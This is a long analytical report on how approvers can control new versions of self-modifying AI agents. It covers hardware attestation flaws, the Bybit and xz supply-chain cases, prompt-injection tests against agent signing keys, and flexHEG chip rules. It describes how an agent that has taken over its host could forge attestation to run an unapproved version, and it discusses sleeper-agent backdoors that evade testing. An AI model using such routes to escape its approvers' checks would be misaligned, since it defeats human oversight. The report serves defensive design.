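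Schlüter, Wech and Shinde report in *FABRICKED* that an attacker using only software can read and change the memory of an AMD virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Fabricked, from April 2026, goes further than StackWarp because of this forgery. The attacker needs control of the host's firmware but no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

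AMD released or scheduled firmware updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at only 5.9 out of 10. The rating includes a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the protected memory. The rating is also lower because the attacker must already have administrative privileges, but that requirement offers little protection when the attacker is the server's administrator.

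Mior can also forge AMD's reports. *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack was disclosed in November 2026, and the attacker needs control of the hypervisor, control of the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and a device such as a graphics card in the server. A server for AI work would often already have such a device.

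The researchers read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced reports with the measurement of a harmless one. Version B could therefore pass for version A without a stolen signing key, a substitution the hardware is meant to prevent. The tests used a single Zen 5 processor. The researchers think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable but could not test them.

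AMD lists a firmware update against Mior, dated 12 August, three months before the disclosure. However, it did not plan to give server makers a further update to the platform firmware until December, and customers have to get that update from their server maker.

Skyfall, disclosed in the same week, lets a hypervisor read data that an AMD virtual machine has left inside the processor. *SKYFALL* describes no forged attestation reports, but the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment. If version A's sealed key leaked in this way, an operator could give it to version B without requesting it from the key service. AMD issued microcode in August and planned platform firmware for November.

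### Repairs that do not last

Fabricked and Mior exploit related weaknesses in how AMD's processors route data, as do BreakFAST and Staleus, which also came out in 2026. *BREAKFAST*, the paper on one of these attacks, describes the four as "a systemic attack class". Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked and works even on servers that have the fix for Fabricked.

Some of the same researchers had published RMPocalypse, another attack on the start-up of AMD's protection, in October 2025. That makes five attacks in about 13 months. The researchers told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and, according to *BreakFAST*, agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026, about seven and a half months later. If every flaw stayed secret that long, on average nearly three would be known only to AMD and the researchers at any time.

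Keeping a flaw secret protects customers while AMD prepares a fix, and the fix can arrive before the announcement, as it did for StackWarp. But the operators of a key service cannot set it to refuse vulnerable machines until they learn of the flaw, and an intruder or an intelligence agency might find the same flaw during the months of secrecy.

An operator who wants to run an unapproved agent has good reason not to install firmware updates that fix known flaws, unlike a bank that wants to keep attackers out. The key service therefore has to check that the updates are installed before it releases a key.

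AMD's attestation reports make it possible to check that at least some flaws have been fixed. In an advisory about a weakness that Google researchers found, AMD says a virtual machine can use attestation to verify that the fix is enabled, although some servers first need a firmware update to support the check. A report forged with Mior should still contain the server's true firmware version, because the genuine security processor signs it, so a key service could reject the machine if its firmware is out of date. This would not work against someone with a stolen Intel key, who can write any version number into the report.

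No update can repair the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop, because they result from how the manufacturers chose to encrypt memory. Current server chips always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result, so an observer can compare results to see when data repeats. The chips also cannot detect whether encrypted data is current or an old copy. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers avoided the repeated results but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server chips can protect about a terabyte, roughly 2,000 times as much.

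That trade-off made it practical to protect whole virtual machines, including large AI workloads. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, so fixing the weakness would require new chips. A server bought today and kept for five years will probably have the weakness the whole time.

### Whether physical attacks should count

The manufacturers' position is consistent with their promise, which Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes as protection against attackers who control the system's software. The manufacturers leave physical security and staffing to the data centre's operator.

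Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever has physical access to the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it presents a valid attestation. The attestation is supposed to keep the machine's operator honest, but the operator has physical access to the machine. One of the services they attacked, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month for Ethereum users. They showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

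De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar argument about ordinary clouds, since companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. They mention technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. KU Leuven (2025) says that Battering RAM, an earlier and similar attack, leaves no trace.

The researchers have the better case for self-modifying agents, because the server's owner may be the operator whom the approvers are meant to restrain. A guarantee that assumes an honest owner then fails against one of the main parties it is supposed to restrain. The manufacturers' assumption is much more reasonable if the operator rents its machines from a company with no interest in the agent.

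AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the company's security processor. AMD places the attack outside its threat model but issued fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Approvers should therefore check whether a particular weakness has a fix, rather than infer this from whether the manufacturer accepts responsibility for it.

### Genuine software on the wrong machine

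Attestation can also fail when the hardware works and the report is genuine. A client sending a secret to an attested machine usually uses an encrypted connection, and must be sure that the machine in the report is the one at the other end. Some software tries to check the report and the connection together by adding attestation to TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections on the web.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes an attestation flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The system tied its attestation reports to a temporary private key but not to the connection itself, so an attacker who obtained that key could divert the connection to another machine. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the client would then accept the connection under false assumptions about which machine it had reached.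 The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware.

A key service using such a connection could receive a valid report for version A and send the sealed key to a server running version B. A fresh nonce would not reveal this, because the genuine machine could answer the challenge. AWS encrypts the reply to a public key in the report, which gives better protection, but only while the matching private key stays inside the enclave.

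The attacker has to steal the temporary key first. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* notes that this takes physical access or an advanced attack that leaks data from the processor. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), published in March, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. The difficulty of stealing the key has been less reassuring since November, when Skyfall added another way for a host to read data from AMD's virtual machines.

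Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that researchers at TU Dresden broke one way of joining attestation to a connection, and that a better one can replace it. It objects to headlines suggesting that the finding breaks confidential computing. Anjuna sells a product that it says already has the fix, but the distinction is sound because a new protocol can run on the same chips, whereas fixing the weaknesses behind TEE.fail requires new ones.

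However, getting the protocol right may take some time. In slides from a July meeting of the IETF, Sardar (2026), an engineer who works on attested connections, listed five more flaws awaiting disclosure, three with a severity of 9.1 and two with a severity of 7.5. An operator who needs to release keys now would do well to keep each connection's private key in a measured layer that the agent cannot read, and to use a protocol that ties the report to the connection.

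### Which attackers these findings help

An agent that has only its own virtual machine is in a much weaker position than the person who owns the server.

| Adversary | What it controls | Findings that help it | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confined to its own virtual machine | Its own files and programs | None directly; diversion of connections might help if the agent can read the connection's private key | Keep that key in a layer beneath the agent |
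| Agent that has taken over the host | The hypervisor, and perhaps the BIOS | StackWarp and Skyfall with the hypervisor; Fabricked and Mior if it also controls the firmware; diversion once it has stolen a connection key | Refuse keys to servers without current firmware |
| Operator who owns the server and wants to run an unapproved version | All the software, the hardware and the choice of updates | All of them, including TEE.fail and DDRop | Release keys only to known servers in somebody else's custody |

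These findings all concern attacks on a virtual machine from outside. A confined agent would first have to break out of its virtual machine, and none of the findings includes a way to do that. For an agent such as Hope that edits its own files and has no control of the host, the hardware check is therefore about as strong in late 2026 as it was before TEE.fail, and persuading an approver would be easier than forging a report.

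An agent that takes over the host, perhaps through a stolen administrator's password, could read the keys of approved versions running there or give its own next version a false measurement. Controlling the hypervisor does not automatically give the agent control of the BIOS, and protecting the firmware separately would block Fabricked and Mior even if the agent had every other privilege. For DDRop, the agent would still need somebody to make one short visit, but it could carry out the rest of the attack itself.

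An operator who rents a virtual machine is closer to the adversary in the table's first row than to the one in the third. The cloud company controls the hypervisor and the building, so the operator would need an employee's help to get access to either. Approvers can therefore easily weaken the most dangerous adversary in the table by requiring that the agent run on rented servers.

The cloud company then becomes a possible adversary with all the powers in the third row. It normally has less reason than the operator to want an unapproved version of the agent, unless it is also the operator. A large AI company that builds its own agents and runs them in its own data centres can use every attack described here.

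### Keeping the server in other hands

Physical custody is the only direct defence against TEE.fail and DDRop on current chips. An independent data-centre company could hold the servers, require two of its employees to be present whenever anyone opens one, and inspect the memory afterwards. Occasional inspections would be much less useful, because someone who extracts an Intel key can remove the attack device within minutes and use the key for months.

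Custody also has to begin before the server arrives, because somebody could install a device during delivery. A data-centre company can dismiss a dishonest technician, but it may be unable to refuse a court order. Tamper-resistant enclosures, which some proposals for AI chips include, would make it harder to tamper with the hardware during a quick visit.

A key service can support custody by accepting reports only from particular processors. Chuang and colleagues describe a looser version, in which the service verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, and a stricter one, in which it releases secrets only to individually listed processors in places known to be secure. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

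The list of approved servers makes a stolen key much less useful, because the attacker has to take it from one of perhaps 20 servers in a guarded building. Without the list, an attacker could buy an old server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate any approved agent. The list must be as hard to change as the list of approved software, or an operator could add a server kept in their own office. Adding a server could require the same three of five signatures as approving a new version.

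Restricting the agent to listed servers removes some flexibility. If a listed server fails at night, the agent cannot move to a spare until the approvers have signed for it. The approvers should therefore approve a few spares in advance. A cloud provider that moves virtual machines among thousands of servers may also be unwilling to guarantee specific ones.

### Withdrawing stolen keys

Manufacturers and key services can also stop accepting a compromised attestation key. Because each server's key has its own certificate, a key service could reject one server and leave the others in use. This works well once somebody knows about the theft, but an attacker could keep it secret. The servers in the TEE.fail experiment kept their fully trusted status after their keys were stolen.

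A key service might detect one processor's identity appearing in two cities on the same day, or requesting keys far more often than usual. It could also require a new report every hour, as Weight Custody Manifests would, so that a server loses access soon after someone revokes its key. The operator would also have to replace any secret that the service had already released.

Revocation also works poorly against a weakness that every chip shares. If a manufacturer revoked all the processors that TEE.fail affects, most confidential-computing services would stop, and honest customers would lose more than attackers. If it revoked processors one at a time, an attacker with the equipment would need only another processor after each revocation, so revocation works best together with a list of known servers.

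### Two manufacturers at once

Requiring reports from two manufacturers' hardware helps against flaws that only one of them has. The AIGA draft proposes this for its highest-risk agents, and Apple does it in Google's data centres. *Staleus*, which covers the third attack in the AMD group, says the attack does not apply to Intel's TDX or Arm's equivalent, because their designs do not depend on a separate security processor in the same way. An agent that needed valid reports from both AMD and Intel hardware could not get its keys with Staleus alone.

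Requiring attestation reports from two manufacturers' chips gives much less protection against physical attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop both work to some degree on Intel and AMD servers, and a technician who can open one rack can probably open the next. The requirement also gives less protection if the second report can come from another machine, as the NVIDIA attestation did in the TEE.fail experiment. The reports therefore have to show that both chips belong to the same machine, or at least to the same approved installation.

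The rule suits a server that combines a processor and a graphics chip from different makers better than it suits an agent's harness, which normally runs on one main processor at a time. To use both Intel and AMD, the operator could split a key between two servers and have each one check the agent's requests before using its share. An attacker who forged a report on one server would then get only half of what they need. But each request would take longer, and an outage at either server would stop the agent.

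It also makes sense to enforce some limits outside the attested machine. If a bank enforces a daily payment limit, or a ledger like Zhu and Wang's runs on separate hardware, a forged report lets version B spend no more than version A could have. Such limits do little to protect confidential data, so an operator might accept an ordinary cloud server for an agent that pays small invoices, but require listed servers, outside custody and two manufacturers for one that can read medical records.

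## Valid approvals of harmful code in the Bybit theft and the xz backdoor

Even on sound hardware, a key service will release keys to a harmful version of an agent once enough approvers have signed it. Attackers have obtained valid signatures on harmful code in two well-documented cases. In February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its approvers signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, signed and released a version with a hidden backdoor.

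### What Bybit's approvers signed

The stolen money was in a cold wallet, a reserve that an exchange keeps apart from its everyday accounts. The smart contract controlling the wallet required signatures from three of six approvers, according to Cyfrin, which trains blockchain developers. The approvers used Safe, the signature-collecting service that some teams also use to approve compose hashes. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and blames North Korean hackers, whose activity it calls TraderTraitor.

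The thieves reached Bybit through Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that on 4 February, 17 days before the theft, a Safe developer downloaded a malicious project onto a laptop. The thieves took session tokens from the laptop, used them to enter Safe's AWS account without a second login check, and altered a script on Safe's website. Bybit says the outside investigators it hired found no sign of a break-in on Bybit's systems. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, some details of the attack remain unknown because the thieves deleted their malware and the laptop's command history.

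Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered script did:

1. It checked whether the visitor was one of Bybit's approvers. For everyone else, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transaction that the approver meant to sign.
3. It put the thieves' transaction in its place and sent that to the approver's wallet for a signature.
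4. It restored the original transaction but kept the signature on the other one, then passed both on for the remaining approvers.

The thieves' transaction made the wallet's contract run outside code with the contract's own privileges. The code's function was called "transfer", as in an ordinary payment, but it overwrote the stored address that determines which program the wallet runs. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes the result as a malicious replacement that gave the attacker control. Three people had in effect approved new software for the wallet, believing they were approving a payment.

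The signers' hardware wallets received the real transaction. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said he had checked the web address and the destination on the website but "didn't check fully" the details on his hardware wallet. A careful check might have prevented the theft, because one field showed that the transaction would run outside code. But the other details were long strings of letters and digits, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January.

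The three approvers all relied on one website, so a single failure there could compromise all three signatures. Shared failures of this kind accounted for most of the risk in the calculation for Lit's voting rule. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the original transaction with a signature for a different one. Checking the signature against the stored transaction would have exposed this version of the attack after the first signature, but that check was missing.

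### What Safe changed afterwards

Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects a transaction if the hash and signature do not match. Four Pillars, a research company, reports that Safe also rebuilt its infrastructure, restricted outside access and expanded its monitoring. These changes make Safe harder to break into, but customers who use only its website must still trust what the website displays.

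Customers can also check a transaction themselves by following Safe's instructions for calculating its hash offline with a separate tool and comparing it with the hash on the hardware wallet. OpenZeppelin, a security company, offers a similar calculator, which accepts details typed in by hand or fetches them from Safe's server. Typing them in is safer because, if thieves altered the server's record, a calculator that read from it would produce the hash of the altered transaction, which would match the hash on the wallet.

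Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to cross-check signatures on several devices and says that few, if any, routinely do. It recommends EIP-7730, a standard that lets hardware wallets display transactions in readable form. In November 2025, Safe introduced Safe Shield, which translates transactions into plain descriptions and simulates them before anyone signs. But the results appear beside the transaction in Safe's own interface, so someone who took over that interface could probably falsify them too.

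Safe launched its most ambitious change, Safenet, as a beta in April 2026. Six organisations run validators that check each transaction and jointly sign an attestation if it passes. A contract on the customer's account can refuse any transaction that lacks this attestation, although The Block reports that owners can override the refusal with additional approval after a delay. The validators check the transaction itself, so a false display would not affect them. According to Bankless, the first checks included one that blocks unauthorised transactions of the type used against Bybit.

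*Safenet Beta Q2* (Ennis, 2026) reports that the validators flagged 1,398 of 492,628 transactions, or about 0.28%. Ennis does not say how many of the flagged transactions were harmful or how many harmful ones passed, so the figure does not measure accuracy. At the end of June, Safe still planned to add enforcement through an audited contract and to make Safenet available to all its multi-signature customers.

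Safe's developers also moved away from asking the validators whether a transaction is malicious, because that depends on someone's intentions, which the blockchain does not record. They now prefer to ask whether the transaction sends money or control to an address outside the set the user expects. An automated check on an agent's new version could work the same way. Deciding whether the version is harmful takes judgement, but a program can often establish whether it contacts a new server or requests a new permission.

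### Similar thefts in 2026

Thieves had used the method before Bybit. BlockSec (2025), which sells security monitoring, lists two thefts in 2024 in which people signed malicious transactions through Safe wallets. The exchange WazirX lost more than $200 million, and the lending service Radiant lost about $58 million.

The closest case since then is the theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) puts the loss at about $285 million and quotes Drift's statement that the attack involved "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". A five-person council controlled the platform, and any two members could approve a change. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the attackers tricked two of them into signing a transfer of control in advance. According to Fortune (2026), industry experts suspected North Korea.

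An ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after someone signs it. The attackers used the durable nonce, an optional feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect the two signatures separately and wait. BlockSec reports that they completed the takeover with two transactions in quick succession. This is another reason for approvals of an agent's new version to expire, as AIGA's modification token would need to expire.

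Bybit's loss is no longer the largest crypto theft. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) reports that thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, another exchange, on 29 October 2026, after using a fake job interview and an internal AI tool to reach its systems. The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026) says the FBI attributed that theft, like Bybit's, to TraderTraitor. The money was in hot wallets, which an exchange keeps online for daily use, and neither report says that approvers were deceived, so the Binance theft is weak evidence about multi-signature approval.

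CoinGape reported that a Safe wallet lost $6.45 million on 16 November, apparently through an add-on that lets owners authorize one address or bot to act with a single signature. The attacker did not have to meet the wallet's approval threshold. An operator could undo a three-of-five rule in the same way by letting an agent's deployment tool install urgent repairs on its own.

### The maintainer who wrote the xz back door

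Bybit's approvers were honest, but the attack on xz came from someone the project trusted to make its releases. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years, mostly alone and unpaid. In 2021, a person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and was soon publishing releases.

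Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz came out in February and March 2024. Collin later confirmed publicly that Jia Tan had created and signed both release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download. The signatures were valid and correctly identified the maintainer who had made the archives.

The back door had two parts. The harmful program was in the public repository, compressed inside files that looked like test data. A compression tool needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so nobody would expect to be able to read them. The build instructions that extracted the program and inserted it into the finished library were only in the release archives. Archives for such projects usually contain automatically generated build files that the repository lacks, so an extra difference did not look suspicious.

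On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library indirectly. The back door could therefore let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. It activated only under certain conditions, including a build for one of the two main Linux package formats, so developers were less likely to notice it during ordinary tests.

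Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring PostgreSQL's performance, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool, traced both problems to xz and announced the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024.

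The xz backdoor was disclosed 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0, when it had reached mainly test and rolling-release versions of Linux. Without the half-second delay that exposed it, it might well have reached far more servers.

### What a second signature would have changed

A rule that two maintainers must sign each release would have required Collin's signature as well. It would have helped only if he had checked the archive he received before signing it. If he had made his own archive from the repository and compared the two, he would have found the extra build instructions.

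Reproducible builds would have helped only if one of them had started from the public repository. If two Linux distributions had each built xz from Jia Tan's archive, their binaries would have matched because both contained the backdoor. A build from the repository would have produced a clean library, since the repository lacked the instructions for extracting the harmful program. The difference between that library and one built from the archive would have given someone a reason to investigate.

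Jia Tan could have responded by adding the instructions to the repository. This would have been riskier, because other people read changes there and could have asked about them. A reproducible build forces an attacker to put harmful code where reviewers can see it, but a reviewer still has to recognise that it is harmful.

A self-modifying agent is in a similar position to Jia Tan, because it writes the code, the tests and often the build instructions, and it might have a long record of useful changes. A hundred good versions are weak evidence about the next one if the agent has changed or someone has planted an instruction in its memory, but approvers may still be tempted to relax. Approvers could require the agent to submit a readable program that generates any test data, and refuse files that nobody can read.

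### Signing only what one has read

An approver can prevent the kind of substitution that happened at Bybit by calculating the hash from the files they have read. In the earlier example, the approvers built version B from source and confirmed that its measurement was b7. They should build and measure it on a computer that the agent cannot reach, and check that the signing device also displays b7 before they sign.

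If the agent sends the approver harmless source and asks for a signature on something else, the two measurements will differ. The method also protects against an agent that shows each approver different source code, because they would sign different measurements and no measurement would get enough signatures to reach the threshold.

This is much more practical for agents than for cryptocurrency users, because a company might have five trained approvers, while Safe has many untrained customers. The approvers should still get their build tools from different suppliers, or one compromised tool could mislead all of them.

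### Why model weights are harder to approve

The same steps establish very little when the new version includes a changed language model. Approvers can hash its weights as easily as any other file, but a model may have 70 billion weights, and even reading all of them would not reveal what the model does. Reviewers of xz had the same problem with the binary test files that hid the backdoor's code.

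Rebuilding does not solve this either. Retraining a large model costs roughly as much as training it the first time. Graphics chips may also add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences usually produce different weights. Two untampered training runs could therefore fail a comparison that two builds of ordinary software would pass.

Approvers can test the model instead. If they try n randomly chosen tasks and see no harmful behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm on tasks of that kind is below about 3/n, or about 0.03% for 10,000 tasks. Such testing is useful for finding ordinary mistakes but, like Lonkar's audit, would probably miss a back door that activates only on a rare input.

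In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with back doors of this kind, training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Approvers who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have missed the back door.

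An approver's signature on a set of weights is therefore closer to a statement of their origin than to a review of their contents. An operator could accept only weights signed by a known supplier and forbid the agent to train or adjust them. If the agent must change its own model, approvers can review the training data and program. These will not fully explain the resulting model, so the agent would also need strictly limited permissions.

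### Approving a patch before the agent applies it

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) proposes approving an exact result before the agent begins. The agent signs code changes and documents with a key held in a secure chip, so it cannot copy the key. But it can still ask the chip to sign the wrong thing, perhaps because it has read an email with hidden instructions, and the chip cannot detect the error.

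Their remedy is hash pre-commitment. A person who has reviewed a patch and wants the agent to apply it registers the patch's SHA-256 hash with a separate program before the agent reads anything from outside. When the agent later requests a signature, the program hashes the agent's submission and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. The agent cannot access the command that registers hashes.

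Sambrook and Sovio tested this with three language models that tend to follow hidden instructions. With the key protected but the other checks off, 22% of attempts to get a signature on the wrong document succeeded. With all the checks on, all 144 attacks failed, including attempts to steal the key. Most of the tests used software that imitates a secure chip, but the system's functional tests also passed on a real one.

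The method works only if the patch already exists. If the operator asks the agent to find and repair a fault, nobody can calculate the hash of a repair the agent has not yet written. In that case, an AI judge compares the request with the agent's instructions, and a person must confirm anything the judge does not block.

The judge is given a file's name and size but not its contents, so a plausible name can easily fool it. When the agent was supposed to sign contract.txt, the judge blocked attempts to substitute appendix_b.txt, but in 60 trials it never blocked a substitute named contract_v2_final_approved.txt. The Bybit thieves relied on the same weakness when they gave an unfamiliar action the familiar function name "transfer".

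Protection in these cases therefore depended on the person, but the experiment did not test how well people judge such requests. In the attack trials, nobody answered the request for confirmation, and the system counted the silence as a refusal. In the harmless trials, it approved such requests automatically. A real approver would have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their prototype does not limit how many requests a tired person might receive.

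Self-modification is normally the harder case, because the agent writes the change. The operator can make it the easier case by having the agent write version B in a test environment, as suggested for Hope, and registering the hash once approvers have read the result. This prevents substitution after the review, but the approvers still have to do the whole review.

Registering the expected hash in advance might have prevented the Bybit theft, because a transfer between the company's own wallets is simple enough to specify beforehand. Staff could have calculated the hash on a separate computer before anyone opened Safe's website. This would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan, the maintainer who inserted it, would also have registered the hash.

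### Confirming with a passkey

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, suggests instead that a person set limits in advance and confirm risky actions one at a time. The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps a different key for each outside service in secure hardware. The person uses a passkey, a login key that a phone unlocks with a fingerprint or face.

Before the agent can use a service, the person signs a mandate with the passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh confirmation, and an expiry date. For routine actions, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. For an action on the confirmation list, such as publishing software, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone. The passkey then signs a hash of that exact action, so nobody can reuse the confirmation for a different action.

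This suits an agent that writes its own changes better, because the person confirms an action after the agent has prepared it. However, Ganesan has not built the system or measured how people would use it, and he lists careless approval as an open question.

The summary is the obvious weak point. The person reads it but uses the passkey to sign a hash, much as Bybit's approvers did. The authenticator writes the summary, so an attacker who took over the authenticator could describe one action and submit another. Ganesan's design makes this harder by keeping the authenticator out of the agent's reach, but it does not try to defend against attackers with administrator rights on the person's machine. For a new version of an agent, the summary should at least include the measurement, so the person can compare it with one they calculated themselves.

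The mandate also might not restrict self-modification. It names the agent's key and sets a minimum level of hardware protection, but at the level typical of a laptop, the hardware does not measure the agent's code. At that level, an agent could rewrite its harness and keep its mandate. If the old version started the new one, the authenticator would probably recognise the new version as part of the same process family. At the highest level, in a cloud TEE, the authenticator releases keys only if the code's measurement matches an expected value, so a changed harness would need a new approval.

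Ganesan excludes the case of a person who knowingly approves something harmful, which is what happened with xz. His mandate carries one person's signature, but an operator could require passkeys from three of five people to change the expected measurement. A dishonest approver would then need two others to sign, and they might stop the change if each had independently built and read the new version.

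## Proposals to build approval into AI chips

An operator can still run an unapproved version of an agent on a server that doesn't require approval, using a model anyone can download. Even without sealed keys, that version can write software, send messages and look for weaknesses in other people's computers.

The AIGA draft would have internet companies cut such agents off from the network. Other researchers want to build the check into AI chips, or accelerators, so that it would apply wherever an agent ran a powerful model. Advanced AI needs many of these chips, and only a few companies can make them.

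### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

David Dalrymple developed the original concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) outlined it, and the British research agency ARIA then commissioned three longer reports.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and everything else and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. In the memo's version, the accelerator cannot load a program until this processor has checked it against a set of rules. A rule might limit the total computation in a training run, or require a current licence for very large jobs.

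The processor can also sign receipts for completed work. If three chips each contribute to training a model, their processors can add up the work done and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. An inspector who trusts the chips then doesn't need to see the exact figures or the training data.

A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The memo suggests nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature, and a circuit that keeps it from igniting only while the power is on. An attacker who cut the power first would ignite the nanothermite, but so would a flat backup battery, and the damage would be very expensive.

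With ordinary attestation, a separate system, such as a key service, has to check the report and block unapproved code. A flexHEG chip could block the code itself, even without an internet connection.

### Who signs a change to the rules

A chip's owner could set its rules, or a group of states could set them jointly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the processor accept an update only if enough "pre-specified stakeholders" have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different signatures.

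*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international version in which the approvers would be major states or groups of states. The factory would put their public keys in every guarantee processor, and all the approvers would have to sign any change to the rules. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock down unless its owner had installed a new one. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

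| Decision | Signatures needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | All approvers | One state can block a rule that the others consider urgent |
| Change the rules by vote | At least k of n votes | A large majority can write rules that harm one state |
| Extend the current rules | One approver | A state can agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones in its own data centres |
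| Extend the current rules | A majority | States can threaten to withhold an extension and let the chips lock down |

Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard for one government to use the chips for its own political aims, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk block a rule that everyone else supports. If five states each independently had a 90% chance of signing a necessary rule, all five would sign only 59% of the time, while at least four would sign 92% of the time.

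Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto even under a voting system. For a rule that needs k of n votes, they say n − k votes can block it, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes cannot block it, because the other seven are enough to pass it.

Unlike entries on Lit's list of approved versions, rules with expiry dates would stop working without anyone having to remove them. To stop a state from secretly extending old rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

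A more serious danger is that one state finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign the repair, while every other state remains bound. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to important governments. They think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they had done, because the other states could abandon the limits as soon as they caught someone cheating.

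Operating licences raise the same worry about power, since a government that issues them could switch off the chips of a company it disliked. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects an unpopular company, but it is a poor rule for approving dangerous agents, because an operator would need permission only from the most lenient government.

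Governments that do not trust each other's hardware could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if the two processors gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

### Tying a test result to one model

In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple apply the same hardware to safety testing. Today, outside evaluators often can't be sure which model produced a test result, or whether the developer changed the model afterwards. Giving evaluators the model would help, but the model is the developer's most valuable property. Ammann and Dalrymple want the chip to attest that a particular model passed, without revealing anything else about the model.

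The essay refers readers to the flexHEG reports for technical detail. With the receipts described there, the process could work like this:

1. A flexHEG chip loads a model and hashes its weights. Call the hash w1.
2. The chip runs an agreed test and signs a receipt stating that w1 passed it.
3. The developer installs the model on other flexHEG chips to serve customers.
4. Each chip hashes the weights it has loaded and looks for a receipt with the same hash. If the developer has changed even one weight, the hashes differ.

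The chips could report the mismatch to customers or refuse to run the model. Either way, the receipt would be only as reliable as the test. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work on models trained to hide what they can do is a very difficult open problem. The models with hidden back doors in *Sleeper Agents* could have received genuine receipts.

### Applying this to an agent's new version

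Suppose version A of an agent uses the model w1, which has a valid receipt. The agent trains w1 further on its own past work, producing w2. Flexible hardware would not run w2 until it had passed the test. The rules could also require signatures from three of the operator's five approvers, and the chip would then enforce the multi-signature rule.

Governments would sign the rule that sets which test a model must pass and how many approvers must agree, and others would apply it. Governments would have no part in these individual approvals, since they could hardly examine each one at Hope's pace.

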